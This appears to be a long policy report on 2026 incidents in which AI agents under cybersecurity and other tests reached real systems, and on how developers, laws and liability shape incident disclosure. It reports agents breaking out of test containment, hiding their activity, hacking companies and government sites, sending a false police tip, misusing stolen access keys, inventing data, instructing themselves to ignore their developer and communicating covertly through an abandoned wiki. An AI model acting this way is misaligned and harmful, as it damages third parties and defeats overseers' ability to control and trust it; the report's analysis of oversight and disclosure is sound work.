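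Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests kept running. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain control of the service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI would have avoided this if it had suspended its tests on 16 July as a precaution.

Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked some of this work. It turned to open-source models instead. After the attack, OpenAI gave it access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. Ideally, a victim would have this access before an attack.

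### How the warning reached Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

- On 23 July, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs. It found signs that its model, Claude, might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day.
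- By 24 July, it had identified break-ins at three organisations, the earliest of which dated back to April.
- On 27 July, it notified Irregular, which had supplied the test environments, and the three organisations. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.
- On 30 July, it published its findings and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

In the most serious case, Claude accessed a company's database and several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

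This is strong evidence that a warning caused a response. Anthropic credits a competitor's announcement, and the dates are consistent with that. Anthropic had held records of the April incidents for about three months without finding them, then found all of them within two days of starting to look. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, and the records of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so nobody was likely to come across the real ones by chance.

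Anthropic's problem also had a different cause from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had overcome barriers, while Claude had used a connection that should not have been there. The warning still worked because Anthropic looked for agents that had reached the internet, rather than for the same flaw. It worked even though OpenAI had initially withheld a good deal. The Record noted that OpenAI didn't name the vulnerable software or say what data the agents had accessed and how long they had had access. Vague warnings did little good in the trials with website owners, but those owners needed instructions, whereas Anthropic's engineers could work out what to search for from a rough description.

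### What Irregular knew and whom it told

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the July review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one of the company's tests asked models to attack an invented business whose name turned out to belong to a real website. In a handful of runs, models from several developers attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

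Each developer would have seen only its own model's attacks, so only Irregular was in a position to notice that several clients' models were attacking the same website. Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April and Google's were in May. If someone had caught an April break-in within a couple of weeks and Irregular had then closed the connection for all its clients, Google's incidents might never have happened.

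Irregular acted quickly after Anthropic notified it on 27 July. It disabled the test, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that it told the affected developers in late July, so within four days at most. OpenAI disclosed a case from an Irregular test on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, and Meta disclosed one the next day. We can't tell whether OpenAI and Meta first heard from Irregular or from Anthropic's public post of 30 July, because Irregular could have told them before or after that post.

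The warning passed from OpenAI to Anthropic through the news, from Anthropic to Irregular in private, and then from Irregular to its other clients. None of these steps is known to have involved the Forum's exchange, which was then 16 months old. Members may have used it in confidence, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public post prompted its review, so it probably had no earlier warning through the exchange. Irregular lists among its lessons the need for clearer ways to coordinate between organisations and for a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as records of what a model did, which suggests it had neither.

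A shared supplier can be an efficient channel because it can fix a problem for several developers at once. ASRS gets a similar advantage when it writes to the office that publishes a faulty chart. But a supplier also has clients to protect. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that after Meta's disclosure, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected. Irregular had told Google days earlier. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* could only note that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

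When Irregular published its findings later in August, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's case was still secret. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that the post gave no dates and treated several break-ins as one incident because they shared a cause. The four companies have disclosed eight break-ins, counting each developer and victim separately. Irregular also traced the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents involved three different scenarios.

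An exchange would need to count both the causes and the break-ins. Developers need only one alert about a shared cause, but the number of break-ins shows how much harm it did and how many chances there were to catch it.

### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google confirmed on 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google said the model stopped by itself in all three cases.

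Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out how far apart the disclosures came. The delay probably did little to reduce other developers' protection, because Irregular had already fixed the problem and Anthropic had described it publicly. But it gave everyone else a misleading picture. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, so in August an outsider could reasonably have thought that Google's tests were safer than its rivals'.

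A developer can therefore respond to a private alert without the public finding out. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* reports that Google worked with its testing partner to change the tests. There would be no public record of either step if the newspaper hadn't asked.

### How long each case took

More cases became public in September and October, and several involved governments. According to the Associated Press, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held health spending totals but no personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident on 24 September after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

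Anthropic had two cases. In the first, it wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, but the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the second case, mentioned at the start of this report, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam.

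Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, found two more incidents. It reported that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada, which it couldn't confidently attribute to OpenAI. All of these attempts seem to have failed.

The table gives the known dates for ten cases. The figures in brackets are days from the start of the event, given as a range where only the month is known.

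| Case | Event | Developer found out | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9), though Hugging Face had already found the break-in | 21 July (10) |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | 24 July (85–114 for the earliest) | 27 July (88–117); one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July (91–120) |
| OpenAI: Irregular's test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
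| Meta: Irregular's test | Unknown | Unknown, probably by late July | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July (57–91) | Unknown | 18 September (110–140) |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 24 September (98) |
| Apparently OpenAI: US Education Department | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September |
| Developer unknown: Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Unknown | 28 September (123) | 28 September (123) |
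| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | October (at least 123 for those in May) |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September (about 70) | Early October (about 77) | 9 October (83) |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay usually came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its earliest break-in and then six days to publish it. In the Philadelphia case, about ten weeks of the twelve-week delay passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Google is the exception, since it kept quiet about the incidents for about as long as they had gone unnoticed, or somewhat less.

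A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have brought Google's disclosure forward by weeks, but the disclosure of Anthropic's break-ins by a few days at most. Disclosing the break-ins much earlier would have required someone to look for them sooner.

Developers have published a discovery date for only four of the ten cases. The UK's AI Security Institute showed in August that more detail is possible, when it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The Record notes that the institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and said when it detected them. Anthropic's review of the case came about eleven weeks later, on 23 October.

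### New failures and old ones

The developers took several protective steps after the July warnings.

- OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and sharply restricted internet access from its research systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.
- Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests. It later paused some training, tightened its security and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary.
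- Irregular reviewed its records, expanded its manual checks of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about security.

OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert had reached staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The pause rule may therefore matter more than the monitoring, because it sets in advance what to do when nobody is sure, as a rainfall trigger does for famine aid.

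Most of the incidents announced from August to October happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, though the run of announcements made it look as though agents kept escaping despite these steps. The earlier incidents include the Medicare, Canadian and Philadelphia cases, all the Google ones, and the visa applications from May. The clearest failure after that date is the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted in August. Anthropic also reported a fourth hacking incident in September, but ETV Bharat doesn't say when it took place.

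The August visa applications are a bad sign, because Anthropic had by then finished the review that it urged others to copy. That review covered cybersecurity tests, but the visa applications came from form-filling practice, and the Philadelphia tip came from an exercise in which a model invented its own tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The underlying problem was much the same, since in each case a model acted on a real system during an exercise. If Anthropic had searched every kind of exercise in July, it might have found the applications from May and prevented the ones in August. However, that search would have been far larger, and OpenAI had pointed only to hacking tests in its announcement.

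It's too early to conclude that new incidents have become rare. If a typical incident takes 70 days to find, as the Philadelphia tip did, most of those after mid-August would still have been undiscovered when the Associated Press published its timeline on 24 October.

### Whether the developers responded quickly

The case that developers responded quickly rests on the events after 21 July. Within 15 days, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests, and Google had learned of its own. That is very fast by the standards of the other fields in this report. Operators of vulnerable websites, for example, often took weeks to install a patch that already existed.

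The case against rests on developers' disclosure record in the preceding months. A Reuters article carried by CNA in November noted that AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. In five of the ten cases in the table, someone other than the developer broke the news, or the developer confirmed it only when asked. Hugging Face announced its own break-in, a newspaper uncovered the Google case, Albanese revealed the Medicare case, and Transluce found the other two. Business Today also criticises OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face attack slowly. This seems unfair, since OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, though the criticism fits the Medicare case better.

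Both accounts are right, because they describe different steps. Developers were slow to notice what their agents were doing, but they investigated quickly once a rival gave them a reason. An alert can therefore help a developer find a past incident as well as prevent a future one, and that discovery may produce another alert. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own agents, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to warn Google.

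An earlier first warning could have been very valuable. If OpenAI had told the other developers on 27 May that its agents were reaching the internet, and Anthropic had searched its records as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April break-ins by about 30 May. Irregular could then have closed the open connection in early June, seven or eight weeks sooner than it did.

But that assumes Anthropic would have treated a near miss as urgently as an attack that had made headlines around the world. OpenAI's own staff didn't treat a near miss that urgently. In July, developers knew an agent had seriously harmed a real company, and they must have wondered whether reporters or regulators would find the next case before they did. A confidential alert about agents that had briefly reached the internet would have put far less pressure on them. The closest example of such an alert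 is Irregular's message to Google, which did lead to changes, but by then the Hugging Face attack was already public.

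## How law, liability and reputation affect what AI developers report

Anthropic and Google learned of very similar break-ins within days of each other in July 2026. Anthropic published its findings within a week, while Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks. AI reporting laws require developers to notify authorities, not the public, so each company could largely choose when to publish. That choice affects how soon other developers hear of a danger, and it depends on how a company expects courts, regulators and customers to react.

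### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
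| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Much the same as California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
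| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Similar to California's | Authorities don't publish the reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
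| Do lessons reach other developers? | Only through a yearly anonymised summary, due from January 2027 | No duty to alert them | No duty to share lessons routinely |

None of these laws requires anyone to alert other developers promptly. If California received a report in February 2027, a rival might first see it in January 2028, as part of a total.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI. The likely reason is that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The theft of passwords, data and code was serious, but it hurt nobody and was far below that level.

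The deception trigger comes closer to applying, since the agents tried to hide what they were doing. But it covers only deception that is aimed at the developer, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that break out of a hacking test show such a risk.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them after becoming aware of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A break-in at another company fits that category much better than it fits California's definitions. But OpenAI may have notified the EU as a precaution, so we can't infer that it was legally obliged to.

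The European rules also have a gap. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, causing no clear security breach or measurable harm. The Next Web points out that the incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

No authority seems to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. California's first summary may contain few or none. We could infer very little from a low number, since even the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify for reporting.

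A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that people comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that compliance with mandatory reporting has been poor in other fields. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients, for example, must track harm to patients, but in 2012 the health department's inspector general estimated that staff had entered only 14% of harmful events into their hospitals' reporting systems. Staff often hadn't thought they needed to report the event. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because their incidents are newer and the definitions are less familiar.

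Penalties may do little to change this in the US. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's maximum for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion is $600 million. California's law also helps information get out by letting members of the public report incidents and by protecting some employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It gives much less help to an engineer worried about a smaller danger.

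### What the federal government has asked for

The federal government became much more demanding in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials President Trump appointed to coordinate AI policy, said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's leaders would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

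No new law backed this demand, and the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October. Two days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the group, told an interviewer that developers were responsible for what their products did. MeriTalk reports that he used the visa applications as an example of why the group was considering mandatory reporting. The group's recommendations are due in February 2027.

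Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The government could then pass those warnings to other developers, but none of the announcements describes a duty to do so.

On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards agency), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define two kinds of event:

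- A control incident is one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise limits their operator set.
- A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An agent that spends money without permission could cause a control incident, even if it doesn't hack anything. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking someone, the attack is not a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction. It may still be a cybersecurity incident.

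These definitions are useful because Wei and Heim found that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. They are much broader than California's. Hoefer explains that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The escape that OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 would probably have counted as a control incident, so under these practices OpenAI would have had reason to notify the government roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

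Under the practices, developers should also look for the same failure in similar agents and share lessons with testing companies and other firms involved. Before resuming work, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

The main weakness is that developers can ignore all of this. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, also objects that the practices are written mainly for developers. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, so advising potential victims on what to record and whom to tell could also lead to earlier warnings.

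### Who would get liability relief

In November the Super Intelligence Force encouraged federal agencies to be more lenient about cyber incidents. Reports disagree about who would benefit.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story, says the US recommendation aims to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies should limit liability for such incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer.

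But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. The group's statement, which he quotes, refers to organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place". This wording fits the victim of an attack much better than the company whose agent carried it out.

A government spokesperson's account of the 12 November meeting, which CNA carried, supports the same conclusion. The spokesperson said officials discussed how to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences, and listed Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item.

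Relief for victims is therefore the more likely meaning. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem, because an AI company can be a victim. Under this reading, the relief could have helped Hugging Face but probably not OpenAI.

Even a victim would get only partial protection. The group was advising federal agencies, which can decide not to bring a case, but that decision doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Lawsuits and investigations can also last much longer than the twelve months of relief, so a company's lawyers would want to know whether a report made during that period would still be protected afterward.

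### How a report becomes evidence

Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those details to protect themselves, but the same details could help someone sue the company.

If an agent damages a company's systems and the company sues the developer for negligence, the company would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. In the Hugging Face case, a plaintiff could cite OpenAI's own account of the June alert to argue that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack two weeks before it happened. Without that account, the plaintiff would have to get this information through a lawsuit.

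The new federal practices could also increase developers' legal risk. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary. A developer that admitted restarting a test without checking its controls would then be admitting that it fell below that benchmark.

Regulators can use reports too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might compare a developer's report with the developer's earlier safety claims. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Shorouk News describes the FTC as moving towards legal action over product safety.

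The FTC's inquiry doesn't show that disclosure leads to investigation. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the disclosure can't have caused it, but it may have given investigators more to ask about. The FTC can also demand internal records, so a developer under investigation gains less by keeping an incident secret.

The states' response is a clearer example of legal trouble after a disclosure. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI might have faced an investigation even if it had said nothing.

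Who receives a report also matters. Developers are being asked to report their own problems to the Super Intelligence Force. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which is investigating the developers. American pilots distrusted a similar arrangement until NASA took it over.

Legal exposure could also make developers respond faster to the warnings they receive. If a developer ignores an alert and later suffers the same failure, the alert is written evidence that it knew of the danger. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 20. Under the cost-loss rule, the developer should act if the chance of harm is above 25%. If ignoring a written warning would add 30 units in damages, the total loss would be 50 and the threshold would fall to 10%.

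But the same fear could make a developer reluctant to receive alerts, or lead its lawyers to insist on reading each one first. An exchange could reduce this risk by requiring each member to name an engineer who receives alerts directly.

Lawyers can also slow the sender down. National Law Review notes that the federal practices don't address legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This can keep an investigation's findings out of court, but a company may lose that protection if it gives the findings to a competitor. The 2015 cyber law prevents this loss only for the information it covers.

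A developer could instead send a short technical alert and keep its full investigation private. For example, it might tell rivals what kind of misconfigured connection had let agents reach the internet, but not who missed the warning signs, which rivals have far less need to know.

### Whether to protect companies that report

GovAI's brief combined its call for safe harbours and near-miss reports with several other proposals. It recommended that governments

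- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use,
- require independent investigations of the more serious events,
- make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible,
- specify which records developers must keep, and
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The last of these would do the most to make responses timely, because it covers the steps that follow a report, which current laws leave out. Better identification of agents would help in cases like the attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada, because nobody can ask for the relevant records without knowing whose agent was involved.

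*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protecting AI developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay into the system when they joined and get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

The bond would increase what a company loses if it is caught concealing information. In the example at the start of this report, exposure costs the company 50 units, but it would disclose only if exposure cost more than 95. The bond would therefore have to be more than 45 units. A bond is easier to enforce than a fine because the company has already paid, but someone would still have to decide whether the company had acted in good faith.

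The main objection to safe harbours is that developers should answer for the harm they cause. Clayton's view that companies are responsible for their products is hard to reconcile with broad immunity. Legal liability can also give developers a reason to take care. Suppose a precaution costs 4 units and removes a 10% chance of an incident for which the developer would pay 60 in damages. The precaution saves 6 on average, so the developer takes it. If a safe harbour cut the damages by 40 for reporting the incident, the precaution would save only 2 on average and the developer would skip it. The safe harbour would then lead to more reporting but also to more incidents.

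A narrower protection avoids much of this problem. The law could bar courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them punish the conduct if they can prove it from other records. Aviation's reporting system has this kind of rule.

Whether this would be enough depends on what the developer fears. Say that the firm in the earlier example faces a cost of 20 from disclosure, made up of

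- 5 because opponents could use the report as evidence,
- 7 from liability for the underlying conduct, and
- 8 from damage to its reputation.

The firm would report if the total were below 11. Barring the report from use in court would lower the total to 15, so the firm still would not report. If the report were also confidential, and this removed 6 of the 8 units of reputational damage, the total would fall to 9 and the firm would report, though it would remain liable for what it did.

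If reports stay confidential, customers and voters can't take those incidents into account when they judge a developer. A reasonable compromise would keep early reports confidential for a limited time, require immediate notice to anyone harmed, and deny protection to companies that report late. A developer could then warn others before finishing its investigation, and the public would still find out what happened.

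There is little direct evidence on how AI developers would respond to any of these protections. The strongest support for them comes from aviation and medicine, where individuals file the reports. Large companies with legal departments may respond less to a protection that leaves other risks in place. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin with a pilot, as GovAI suggests.

Legal protection is harder to design for international reporting, because a report that can't be used in an American court might still be used in a European one, and the reverse. Singapore's proposed international pilot would face this problem if it handled detailed accounts of failures. It could avoid much of the difficulty by starting with short technical alerts, which contain less evidence of fault, and near misses, which usually leave nobody with damages to claim.

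### What disclosure costs companies in other industries

Studies of share prices best measure reputational damage, although they concern companies that suffered cyberattacks. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. A company worth $100 billion would lose about $2.1 billion, far more than California's maximum fine.

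The fall in a company's market value after a privacy breach is announced may not last. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a statistically significant fall on the day of the announcement, but the effect then shrank and was no longer significant. A chief executive who planned to stay for years might reasonably not worry much about it.

Companies appear to lose more market value when outsiders expose a cyberattack than when they disclose it themselves. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones in the month of discovery.

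A manager who cared only about the share price would disclose an attack whenever the chance of exposure was above 0.7/3.6, or about 19%, assuming the disclosed and withheld attacks were otherwise alike. They probably weren't, because the researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. Part of the larger fall therefore reflects the attack itself and not the attempt to hide it. The study also can't include attacks that never came out, where withholding the news didn't lower the share price.

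These findings fit with those of Obaydin and colleagues, who found that laws requiring disclosure seemed to make managers more inclined to withhold bad news. Together, the findings suggest that companies hide incidents partly because disclosure is costly, and that those caught doing so pay more.

The numbers are hard to apply to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the summer of 2026, so they had no share price to measure. Google and Meta did, but a few test incidents are tiny compared with their other businesses. The studies also cover companies that were attacked. Customers may blame a company more if its own product carried out the attack, or they may see a powerful agent as a sign of a powerful product.

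### What AI developers gained and lost by disclosing

The clearest evidence that exposure affects an AI developer is OpenAI's response to the discovery of its agents' posts on the German wiki. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 of these posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. It published them on 16 September.

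OpenAI knew about the wiki and decided to say nothing, according to a Reuters report cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been an honest judgement, but other developers might have wanted to know that agents were using abandoned websites to communicate.

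OpenAI published the new policy only 12 days after the researchers' report, so the report very probably influenced its timing. But OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face and might have published something similar later without the report. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

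Under the policy, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety staff then put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe as follows:

- OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and these will usually be complex ones that involve other organisations.

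OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees whose managers overrule them can take a case to senior leaders, which gives engineers some influence over disclosure, though the company still makes the final decision.

The deadlines are short, but they don't cover the cases that could do the most damage. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Also, if time is counted from when staff assign a case to a track, a case could wait months to be assigned and still meet the target.

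Alongside the policy, OpenAI published six cases:

- An unreleased model added instructions to its own working notes that told it to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected sets of notes.
- During training, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's access keys and used one without permission. It then made up the figures it had failed to find.
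- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, so that they could cite one of them or use an image search.
- Models used an internal software store to pass requests and answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites, although they had been told to use only local files.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives some of the dates when OpenAI discovered these cases. OpenAI found the altered notes on 9 August, 38 days before publication, the hidden mistakes on 9 July, 69 days before, and the use of the access key on 25 May, 114 days before. One of the file uploads happened in October 2025 but seems to have gone unnoticed for about seven months, until 25 May. As with the break-ins, a disclosure deadline would have shortened only the delay between discovery and publication.

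OpenAI said the six cases weren't a complete list and couldn't show how often its models misbehave. The best test of the policy is whether OpenAI reports future cases on time, and outsiders can check this only if it keeps publishing discovery dates. A company's description of its own procedures is weaker evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said it had incident response programmes and was improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. Eight months later, the leaders who handled the crash before the Hugging Face attack didn't know about their agents' message board.

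Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that OpenAI's new policy was a step in the right direction and could encourage other developers to do the same, though he noted that the process was still internal and voluntary (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

Late notice mostly brought criticism. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened. That would put the notice at about 10 September, two weeks before the prime minister complained publicly. Philadelphia police objected that Anthropic took about two months to find and report its model's false tip, though most of that delay was in finding it.

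Anthropic also got little credit for being the one to report the visa applications to the government. Within days, officials issued their warning to the industry, and Clayton later used the case to argue for stricter rules. A rival could conclude from this that keeping quiet is safer, or from a newspaper's exposure of Google that reporting is safer. Nobody seems to have measured whether either company lost customers.

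Rivals' disclosures may make it easier to admit an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents, often months late. A company that admits its agents broke into someone's systems looks unusually careless if it is the first to do so, but much less so if three competitors already have. If so, Google would have suffered less harm to its reputation by disclosing in early August, just after three rivals had, than it did by waiting until September.

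Plans to sell shares could also encourage candour. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa and Philadelphia cases. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its share offering, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to publish bad news before the offering. If so, it is less likely that government pressure or fear of exposure prompted the October disclosures.

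Faster publication would help other developers, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, because anyone can read a public report. If OpenAI's policy had existed in May and had counted its deadline from discovery, the stolen access key case would have been public by 10 June, even on the 12-day track. That was a month before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents also used other people's passwords. But a single model misusing a single key is easy to dismiss, and the report would have helped only if rivals had taken it seriously enough to check their own agents.
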